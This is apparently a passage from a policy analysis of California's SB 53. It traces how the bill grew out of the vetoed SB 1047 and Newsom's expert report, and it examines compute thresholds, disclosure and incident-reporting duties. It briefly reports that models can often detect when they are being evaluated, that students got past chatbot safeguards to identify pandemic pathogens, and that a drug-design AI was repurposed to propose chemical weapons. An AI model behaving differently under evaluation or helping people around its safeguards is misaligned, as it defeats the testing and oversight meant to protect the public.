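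The bill called for a group of 14 people to design the cluster, not build it, and to report by the start of 2027 if the legislature funded the work. Alan Rozenshtein, Frazier's co-host, pointed out to Wiener that training a leading model might cost billions of dollars by the time the group reported. Wiener did not dispute that funding was a problem, but said the programme at least got the state's "foot in the door". More than one University of California campus had told him it wanted to host the cluster.

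### What the sequence gained and what it left open

In the spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 organisations supporting the small bill and none opposing it. The committee recommended the bill for the consent calendar, which is for measures expected to face no dispute. On 28 May the Senate passed it by 37 votes to none. That was only a modest achievement, because the Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 a year earlier. Wiener remembered the first three months after he introduced SB 1047 as almost silent.

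Wiener certainly gained a bill that had already passed one house when the experts published their final report in June. In July he could add disclosure duties based on that report without starting again. LegiScan records no votes against the bill before 29 August. In September the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, its only floor vote on the new duties. Because the most important provisions were added after the Senate first passed the bill, they avoided a round of Senate hearings. This helped the bill but also meant less scrutiny.

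In return, Wiener gave up the chance to propose requirements first. Until July, SB 53 contained no requirement for companies to test models, write safety frameworks, hire auditors or report incidents. If the governor's experts had recommended only further study, Wiener would have had to choose between a bill that did little about catastrophic risk and another fight without their support. But he had promised only to consider their recommendations, so he could still add more or less than they advised.

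## The governor's expert report and the phrase "trust but verify"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the governor's experts had published any findings, but he tied the bill to their work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only declared an intention to pass safeguards for frontier models, which might include the findings of those experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom had demanded a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he expected the group to provide it. Its members wrote mainly about policy instead. They argued that the state could act before the evidence was complete, by making AI companies disclose more about their models.

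### From a forecast to a policy paper

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office asked the experts to help California design "workable guardrails" and to analyse where frontier models were heading. The office published remarks from the three leads that day, and none of them promised a forecast. Fei-Fei Li said California should rely on scientific evidence when deciding how to encourage innovation and reduce risk. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar spoke of "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment". Jennifer Tour Chayes wanted to protect people from "bad actors and grave harms" while keeping the innovation economy strong.

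By December the second task had shrunk to a literature review, which would summarise existing measurements without adding new ones. The leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models announced that their draft would include a review of recent research on what frontier models could do and what risks they posed.

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing. The experts who reviewed the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting the more dramatic claims about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) reports more than 60 further submissions from the public. Academics, businesses and non-profit groups each sent at least a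 quarter of them.

The writers took the danger somewhat more seriously in the final June report than in the March draft. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a newsletter article on the draft, quotes its warning about the consequences of inaction if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" are right. The final version changes this phrase to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks". Both versions say the writers are uncertain whether such people are right. The final version also adds several paragraphs of new evidence and says more about how state rules relate to federal ones.

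That last subject had become urgent because Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom released the final report under a headline attacking President Trump, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). Soon afterwards, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from its budget bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

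### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bommasani and colleagues start from the "evidence dilemma" in Bengio's international report, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. They also follow that report in sorting harms by the strength of the evidence. The evidence is firm for scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and violations of privacy. It is growing but unclear for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and models that escape human control. Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent harms in the second group. If Newsom wanted proof of harm, no bill on catastrophic risk could have satisfied him in 2025.

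The report first deals with this by widening what counts as evidence to include historical comparison, modelling, simulation and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. But physicists agree about nuclear explosions, whereas the report says experts disagree on whether AI will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

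Their second answer had more influence on the bill. They recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information officials need to write later ones. Developers know the most about their own models but tell the public little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani also led, scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for the steps taken to reduce them and 15 per cent for the effects of models once in use. If the state made companies publish more, protected outside testers and whistleblowers, and collected reports of accidents, legislators could use what it learned to write better rules.

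Newsom's experts argued that the missing evidence he had treated as a reason to refuse a bill was a reason to pass one. But their argument justifies only rules that produce information, not a ban on releasing dangerous models, which SB 1047 would have imposed.

Requiring disclosure also leaves a gap, because companies cannot disclose what they do not know. Bommasani and colleagues concede that developers' transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have". A company that must publish its test results, but need not run any tests, might prefer not to run them. SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring the tests.

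Some commenters on the draft raised related doubts, saying that incentives affect the quality of what companies disclose and that California might lack the expertise to regulate AI. The report also discusses "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change. It suggests that a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and acting on them would help, but it does not supply one. A legislator would not learn from it what finding should lead to a stricter law.

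### The historical cases

The report supports early disclosure largely with historical examples. It uses the internet to show that early design choices are hard to undo. The first engineers built the internet for a small, trusted community, and researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial.

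The tobacco industry shows what companies can do with private knowledge. By the 1950s independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm while they publicly stressed uncertainty. They lobbied for a one-line warning on each packet, whereas South Dakota legislators had proposed a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then blocked stronger state ones, a precedent that was relevant in June 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. The companies settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

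The report uses the oil industry to argue for independent assessment and for trusting good projections. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report argues that outside experts with access to this work could have helped governments act sooner. It cites the Stern Review, a British study that put the cost of reducing emissions at 1 per cent of global output a year and the cost of inaction at 5 per cent or more.

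Three shorter examples show regulation working. Regulators re-evaluate pesticides as knowledge improves and allow exemptions in emergencies. Building codes prescribe even the height of a stair, yet builders still put up houses every day. Seat belts save thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful, although in 1984 65 per cent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

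These cases make a good argument for disclosure when a company is hiding something. Tobacco and oil companies concealed strong evidence of harm, but AI companies may not know how dangerous their next models will be. The writers say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety reports, but voluntary publication is a weak safeguard because a company can stop when the results become embarrassing.

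The selection of cases is more troubling. None of the six involves an early alarm that proved mistaken and led to a costly, useless rule, so the report gives no historical example of that half of the evidence dilemma.

### What the experts recommended

The report endorses no particular bill. The writers say companies should disclose more about five subjects: how they obtain training data, how they manage risk, how they protect models from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. They favor public disclosure because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. They expect the cost to be low, since companies already produce much of this information for themselves.

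They also caution that American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information it requires is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A company's list of the tests it ran would probably qualify, but its judgement of how likely a catastrophe is might not.

Because developers cannot find every danger themselves, the report also calls for assessments by third parties, people the developer neither employs nor pays. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, but companies' terms of service often forbid it. The report therefore supports a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also calls for a system for passing on what researchers find, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

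The report suggests that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers even when the conduct they disclose breaks no law, as Wiener's February version of SB 53 already did. It gives the example of an employee who sees the company release a model in breach of its own safety policy. The report deliberately leaves enforcement aside.

For accidents, the report recommends adverse event reporting, modelled on the systems that collect reports of aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would be required to report, while users could do so voluntarily. The report says the state should begin with a short, precise list of harms, so that trivial reports do not bury important ones, and revise the list as it learns. It also warns that people under-report even where the law requires reports, and that reviewing reports costs money. The federal cybersecurity agency expected its mandatory system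 to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

A reporting system based on past harm is poorly suited to catastrophes, because the first report might come too late. The aviation systems that the expert report praises also collect near misses, and a law on catastrophic risk would need to do the same.

The last recommendation concerns which companies a law should cover. Legislators could set a threshold by the size of the company, the cost of training, a model's performance on tests or its effect on society. The writers advise choosing whichever fits the purpose of the rule. They agree with Newsom that training compute is a poor measure of risk by itself, but think it may work as a cheap first filter. The alternatives closer to his wishes have problems too. Nobody can count a model's users before its release, and a developer that lets people download its model may never know how they use it.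 (The writers describe SB 1047's threshold as $100 million in training costs and omit the 10^26 operations that the bill also specified.)

### What "trust but verify" means

Ronald Reagan made the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" famous during arms control talks with the Soviet Union. Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus applied it to AI soon after the veto, in their advice for the Carnegie Endowment. Klaus then joined the Working Group's writing team, which may explain how the phrase reached the report. It seems to have gained importance between the March draft and the June version. In the draft, as MultiState quotes it, the transparency principle ends with "public trust", while the June version continues "as part of a trust-but-verify approach".

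Bommasani and colleagues define "trust but verify" as recognising developers' expertise in their own technology while making sure others can independently check their claims. They say protections for whistleblowers and researchers strengthen this checking. In arms control, verification came to include inspectors with a right of entry. Bommasani and colleagues say confidential disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be appropriate, but they do not say who must check a company's claims or how often.

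Supporters of SB 53 could therefore apply "trust but verify" to quite different rules. In July 2025 Encode AI called the amended bill a "trust-but-verify" approach. At that point the bill relied on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, and said this would implement the Working Group's recommendations on third-party assessment. The committee had some basis for this, because the group's report mentions "third-party auditing" among the lessons of its historical cases. But the report's detailed proposals would protect researchers who volunteer to test models, and would not require companies to hire anyone.

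### What the experts left out

The report's largest omission is liability. It mentions lawsuits several times, usually as something that better disclosure would help companies avoid. It calls litigation "reactive and piecemeal" and argues that a developer whose safety practices outsiders have verified would face fewer claims. It does not discuss what duty a developer owes to the public, who should pay after a catastrophe or whether the state should be able to sue. Newsom's letter called for severe consequences for bad actors, but the report barely addresses what those should be. It also does not recommend that developers be able to shut their models down.

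*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), a submission by staff of the Institute for Law & AI, argued that liability suits uncertain conditions. This is a serious point, because a company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to investigate risks that legislators cannot yet specify. The submission added that insurance could complement clear liability but not replace it, and that shielding companies from lawsuits would be risky. The final report clarified that its safe harbour would protect researchers, not AI companies, but it did not develop the case for liability.

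The omission mattered to Wiener because he could leave liability out of SB 53 without departing from the experts' advice, although they had not advised against including it.

### How supporters of SB 1047 received the report

Wiener immediately praised the draft, saying in a statement quoted by MultiState that its "brilliant research" confirmed that policymakers "must act with haste" to impose reasonable guardrails. This was stronger than the experts' wording. They had warned that the opportunity to act might not last, and CalMatters (2025) summarised their advice on whistleblowers as a suggestion that lawmakers "consider" new rules. Wiener also said his office was deciding which recommendations to put into SB 53. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, was relieved, and titled its post *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*.

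The sponsors of SB 53 used the final report mainly as an endorsement. Teri Olle, who had earlier doubted the governor's experts, said adopting their protections would put California on "the right side of history". Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said the report reflected a growing consensus on transparency and that SB 53 would provide "exactly that". Neither mentioned liability in the press release.

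Some supporters also adopted the argument about evidence. *What They Are Saying*, a September collection of endorsements from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of the AI company Elicit, as saying SB 53 would help provide "all the evidence we need" for policy decisions, which is far more than the Working Group had promised. Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher who had reviewed the experts' draft, said more cautiously that the bill would produce public information that could help reveal threats in time.

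Several observers noticed that the experts' advice closely resembled the bill Newsom had rejected. MultiState found this the most surprising thing about the draft, especially since Li had lobbied against SB 1047. It pointed out that the bill had also included whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, public disclosure and incident reporting. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that the recommendations "mostly mirrored" the vetoed policies, and noted that the draft did not seriously discuss liability.

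The experts' report resembles SB 1047 mostly in subject. The bill would have made developers test their models, hire auditors and keep dangerous models off the market. The experts recommended disclosure about testing and safety, and wrote in general terms about checking it. Still, MultiState thought the draft report might indicate the most that Newsom would sign, which was useful for Wiener to know.

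### Whether Newsom got his trajectory analysis

The report comes closest to what Newsom requested in a short account of how AI had changed since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated one of its systems medium risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and acting without supervision. By April it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic warned in February that its next model might need stronger safeguards, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for helping with cyberattacks. On one virology test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists.

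These findings show a trend over a few months, and they are better evidence than Wiener offered in 2024. They come largely from companies' own reports, which also supports the experts' case for requiring disclosure. But Bommasani and colleagues did not project the trend forward, estimate when models might reach a dangerous level or say which rule each level would justify. They recommended modelling and simulation but did none themselves. They also cited research suggesting that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, in which case tests may understate the danger.

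Newsom's office seems to have adjusted its description accordingly. Its March press release, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), still calls the experts' assignment a "trajectory analysis" but calls the draft itself only a "science-based analysis" of capabilities and risks. The June release makes the same distinction, and the announcement that Newsom had signed SB 53 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) also omits "trajectory" when describing the report.

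The experts may have thought an honest forecast was impossible while specialists disagreed so widely. But they also called the evidence for the gravest risks "inconclusive", and Newsom praised their report anyway. People who thought his demand for evidence was a pretext could take his praise as support for their view. He may equally have wanted credible experts to tell him which rules the existing evidence could justify. They had done that for disclosure, but not for the heavier duties in SB 1047.

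## Whether the new bill answered the objection to a compute threshold

The most specific complaint in Newsom's veto message was that SB 1047 covered AI models based on the cost and amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 still uses computation to determine which models it covers. On 11 September 2025, less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee that the bill's requirements would now apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He called this "consistent with what we did with SB 1047", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters (2025). The number was the same, but Wiener had changed most of the rules around it, and some of the changes took SB 53 further from what Newsom had asked for.

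### How the coverage rules changed

In its final form, SB 1047 covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from the average market price of rented computing power when training began, according to the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The two thresholds were equal if 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If that price fell to 50 cents, the effective threshold would rise to 2×10^26 operations, the amount $100 million would then buy. As computing got cheaper, larger models would have escaped the bill. Supporters still valued the cost test because it was easy to explain to worried start-ups. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* put the dollar amounts first, as the one thing a reader had to know.

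Under a separate rule in SB 1047, a company that used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. The drafters apparently meant the original developer to remain responsible after smaller changes, but they worded the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies badly. Read literally, it includes only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which leaves out the cheap modifications that almost anyone could make.

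Wiener's early drafts of SB 1047 included a second test, based on capability, for whether the bill covered a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April 2024 as an alternative to the 10^26 test, and the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* summarised it as "other models with similar capabilities". The final bill left it out. A capability test would have answered part of Newsom's later objection, because it could have covered a model that matched the largest ones with less computation. But developers could not have applied it with confidence before training, and a model that was good only at biology might still not have been covered.

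When Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53 in July 2025, he dropped the cost test but kept the compute threshold. The bill then applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. The duties also covered a large developer's smaller foundation models, and the developer had to explain in its safety framework why it left any of them out. This partly answered Newsom's objection, since a large developer's model would no longer be exempt just because it was small.

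The July bill also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to include developers that had few resources or were far behind the frontier. An Attorney General who found that such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk would have had to promptly send the legislature a proposal.

At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to limit the bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic. To justify the change, it cited the doubts of Newsom's experts about relying on compute alone. But the experts had also warned against tests like this one, which are based on a developer's general characteristics. They called such tests "generally undesirable" because small organisations can build influential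 and risky models.

Wiener rewrote the rules again in early September. SB 53 as signed, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

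Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller ones need only publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers of any size no longer have to make disclosures about foundation models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

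### Three developers under each version

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends several hundred million dollars to train a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 operations. A start-up with $50 million in revenue spends more than $100 million of its investors' money to train another with 2×10^26 operations. A small laboratory that has never trained anything larger builds a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations.

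| Version | Large company, 3×10^26 | Start-up, 2×10^26 | Biology model, 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Full duties | Full duties | No duties |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Full duties | Full duties | No duties |
| SB 53 with the 16 July amendments | Full duties | No duties | No duties |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Full duties | Lighter duties | No duties |

Only the start-up's position changes. The July revenue test would have exempted the start-up from every duty, even though it had enough money to train a frontier model. Revenue is a poor measure of what a young AI company can do, because investors may pay for years of training before it sells much. Revenue also lags behind the technology, so a start-up that released a very powerful model in its first year of large sales would not count as a large developer until the following January.

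The September amendments therefore loosened the rules for some companies and tightened them for others. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had full duties under the July amendments but now has lighter ones. The start-up with $50 million went from no duties to a few. Adam Billen of Encode mentioned only the second effect when he told the committee that the amendments added requirements for small developers.

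The biology model is the kind of case Newsom raised in his veto message. Its training would use a hundredth of the threshold compute, and no version of the bill covers it. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the training would cost about $1 million, which many research laboratories could afford.

In one respect SB 53 is further from Newsom's position than SB 1047 was. SB 1047 applied to any AI model of sufficient size and cost, so it would have covered a big enough biology model. Wiener limited SB 53 to foundation models, which are general-purpose, so it probably excludes a model designed for a single scientific field, however much computation goes into it.

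The laboratory might instead fine-tune someone else's frontier model on biological data. If it used 10^24 operations, the original developer would probably still have had duties for the modified model under SB 1047, subject to the badly worded clause. Under SB 53 the laboratory would not be a frontier developer, because it would not have used 10^26 operations itself. It is less clear how far the original developer would be responsible for the modified model. Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) asked Wiener to specify that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model.

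### The case for counting operations

Newsom's experts had said that compute might work as an easy first filter. Its greatest advantage is that a developer can apply it before there is a model to test. SB 53 applies from the start of training, so an employee who sees something dangerous during training may already have legal protection. A rule based on tests of the finished model could not protect employees that early.

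The alternatives are also harder to administer. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, when it advises on new definitions, to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since outsiders must estimate how many operations a company used from what they can learn about its chips and how long it ran them. Still, two engineers with the same records should agree on the number, whereas "actual risks", the standard in Newsom's veto message, would invite a dispute over every model.

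A model's training compute also tracks its ability to some extent. The committee attributed progress in AI mostly to scaling, or putting more resources into training, and concluded that the frontier models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation. The Secure AI Project and other groups argued in a joint letter that a threshold of 10^26 operations picks out companies spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training, which can easily afford to publish a safety plan.

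A compute threshold used as a first filter can address Newsom's complaint that a size-based rule burdens harmless models, but not his complaint that it misses dangerous ones. Someone can look more closely at a model the filter selects and decide that it is harmless. SB 53 provides for this by requiring a large developer to describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. But nobody takes a second look at the models the filter rejects, so any dangerous ones among them are still missed.

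Wiener reduced the burden on companies mainly by requiring less of them. A company that sells a frontier model for summarising e-mail must still publish a framework, but it does not have to hire an auditor or judge whether releasing the model would be unreasonably risky. Because compliance costs less, it matters less that the bill covers some harmless models.

At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, pressed Wiener on dangerous models that the rule might miss. She suggested that "nefarious actors" might have less than $500 million in revenue and so be "under the radar". Wiener replied that developers can design large models to be harder to misuse, and that start-ups should not have the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI. He called this "striking a balance" and accepted that someone could always ignore the law. This is a fair defence of lighter duties for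 start-ups, but it does not justify exempting small biology models entirely, unless they are less dangerous than large general ones.

In the new bill's findings, the legislature declared that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary. Wiener and the sponsors thus accepted Newsom's forecast about small models but treated it as a reason to legislate later, even though Newsom had objected to a partial law in 2024.

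Wiener also told the committee that the whistleblower protections would apply to smaller models. However, they cover only employees of frontier developers. The law would protect an OpenAI employee who warned about one of the company's smaller models, but not anyone at the biology laboratory.

### Cheaper training, distillation and specialised models

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) conceded the main technical objection, which is that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computation to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A fixed threshold would then miss more of the dangerous models each year.

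In the same analysis, the committee listed R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 as examples of modern frontier models. The trade groups used DeepSeek to argue that small companies can build powerful models and that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. So some critics of SB 1047 did object, at least in their stated position, to leaving small developers out, which weakens its supporters' claim that nobody shared Newsom's concern.

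Their objection had limits. They proposed no way to measure a model's risk before training, and in the same passage they complained about the cost to developers of capable but responsible models. TechNet's largest members would also benefit if smaller rivals had to follow the same rules. DeepSeek's size counts against the revenue test, but not directly against the threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1 is better evidence against that threshold, because it led the field in 2024 and does not appear to have reached it.

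Newsom's experts had also warned that a revenue test might catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

Rising spending makes the threshold less selective. The committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computation to train as those of 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. If that happens, models well behind the frontier will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold could then cover models that are not among the most advanced and still miss some dangerous ones trained with less computation.

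Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, creates a different gap. The small model can acquire some of the larger one's skills with much less computation. SB 53 counts the operations used to train and later modify a model, but does not mention those that went into the model it imitates. If the $10 billion company distilled its 3×10^26-operation model into a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 operations, the small one would not count as a frontier model. The July version would have covered both as the work of one large developer. If a small rival did the distilling, no version of SB 53 would have covered the result. How much this matters depends on how well dangerous skills survive distillation, which a count of operations does not measure.

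Some of the best evidence for Newsom's warning about specialised models comes from the committee's account of the dangers of frontier models. The committee reports that in 2022 researchers took an AI system designed to find new drugs and modified it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. SB 53 would not cover this specialised tool. The experiment does not prove that such a tool could cause a catastrophe, since somebody would still have to make the chemical and release it, but it makes Newsom's warning more than speculation.

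The committee's example for biological weapons involved general-purpose chatbots, which seems to favour SB 53, but they may have been below the bill's compute threshold. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got around the chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The chatbots also described how to make the pathogens and suggested DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A year later, the campaign for SB 1047 was still saying that a model above 10^26 operations would be substantially more powerful than any in existence. If so, the students had used models below the threshold. Supporters of the threshold can reply that the students only gathered information, some of which may have been available elsewhere. They can also say that larger models will give more useful help, which is plausible but also a forecast.

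### Keeping the definition up to date

Newsom had also asked for adaptability, but the threshold he signed was harder to update than the one he had vetoed. Under SB 1047, a state agency's yearly revisions of the threshold would have been binding. SB 53 only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass any change. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, points this out in *California's SB 53* but still credits the arrangement with making the definitions adaptable. That seems generous, because the legislature could amend the law without a report.

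The Department may recommend replacing compute with a test of what models can do, whereas the agency in SB 1047 could change only the number of operations in the threshold. But SB 53 directs the Department to focus its definitions on models at the frontier and on well-resourced developers, which leaves out small specialised models.

The July bill came closer to answering the objection, because it required the Attorney General to propose a response if less well-resourced developers began to pose a substantial risk. The September amendments removed that duty and the Attorney General's power to change the definition. Wiener and Billen both told the committee that they had negotiated those amendments with Newsom's administration, so his office had a chance to ask for wider coverage before he signed.

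## From liability and shutdown duties to disclosure and incident reporting

In SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, but dropped liability and the duty to be able to shut a model down, which Newsom had not mentioned. SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. SB 1047 would have required those things too, but it would also have set a standard of care, banned the release of some models and allowed the state to sue for damages after a disaster.

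### The bills side by side

The table shows what each bill required of the largest developers. The column for SB 1047 follows the final text from the California Legislature, and the one for the signed law follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The middle column shows SB 53 as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended it on 16 July 2025, with Wiener's agreement. That version was in most respects the bill's most demanding.

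| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 16 July 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No duty; a finding mentions due care | No duty; a finding mentions due care |
| Safety framework | Write it, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Write it, implement it, publish it in specific detail | Write it, comply with it, publish it |
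| Release of a model | Not if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it promptly | Developer must disclose whether it can | No mention |
| Use inside the company | If the risk was unreasonable, only for training, testing and legal compliance | Publish risk assessments | Send OES summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
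| Safety incidents | Tell the Attorney General within 72 hours | Tell the Attorney General within 15 days, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Tell OES within 15 days, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Damages for harm | Attorney General could sue | No new power to sue | No new power to sue |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |

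### Care, release and shutdown under SB 1047

Reasonable care is the ordinary test of negligence. A court asks what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have done, given how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. SB 1047 applied that test to catastrophes. A developer's safety framework had to specify protections that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Another clause required developers to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures, so a company could not treat its own framework as the limit of its duty. But Mowshowitz explained in his guide to the bill that the framework's quality, and whether the company had followed it, would have helped a court decide whether the company had been careful.

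The legislature accepted some risk, since almost any capable model might help a poisoner in some way, but it did not define when a risk became "unreasonable". The Board of Frontier Models and its parent agency would have issued guidance, and judges would have had to settle the rest. Like makers of cars and drugs, developers could not have been sure that a court would find their honest best efforts sufficient after a disaster.

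The ban on release used the same standard. If a model posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not offer it to customers or the public, or use it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. For example, a company could not have kept such a model in-house to write software.

Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that others had downloaded, which a developer cannot switch off. The legislature required the developer to set its own conditions for a shutdown in its safety framework and then implement the framework as written. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might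 by then depend on the model.

The Attorney General could have enforced all this in court. The Assembly privacy committee's summary of the bill lists injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), damages, punitive damages and legal costs among the remedies. The large civil penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or imminent danger.

The $10 billion company in the earlier example, whose training compute would have cost about $300 million, would have faced a maximum penalty of $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. It would not have faced a penalty that large for publishing its framework late if the delay endangered nobody.

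### The expansion of SB 53 in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Wiener added disclosure duties to a bill that had contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. A large developer would have to describe "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risk, what it did to reduce that risk, how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments and how it would respond to an incident. It would have to publish its assessment results with each new model. If it hired outside assessors, it would have to disclose how much access they had before release and whether it had restricted what they could tell the public or the government.

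Wiener required a developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, but he did not bring back the ban on dangerous releases. A company could therefore have had to announce that its product might kill or injure more than a hundred people and explain why it was selling it anyway. A week later the committee extended the requirement to every release, so publishing reasons no longer implied that a release posed a catastrophic risk.

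The committee made several other additions on 16 July. Developers would have to say what level of ability made a model dangerous and what they would do when a model reached it. Companies already used such thresholds in their own reports, and the committee thought outside experts could check a model against them. It added the 24-hour deadline because police can act at once when they learn that a model has helped someone develop a biological weapon, and it doubted the Attorney General could respond as quickly. It also proposed the outside audits, which would start in 2030.

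Wiener had left the amount of the penalties blank, and the committee filled it in with a sliding scale. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, would cost a company at most $10,000, and it would have 30 days to correct its first one. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that. Cases in between would cost up to $100,000. Newsom had called for "severe consequences for bad actors" in his veto message, and the scale reserved its heaviest penalties for knowing violations that put people in danger.

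### What Newsom signed

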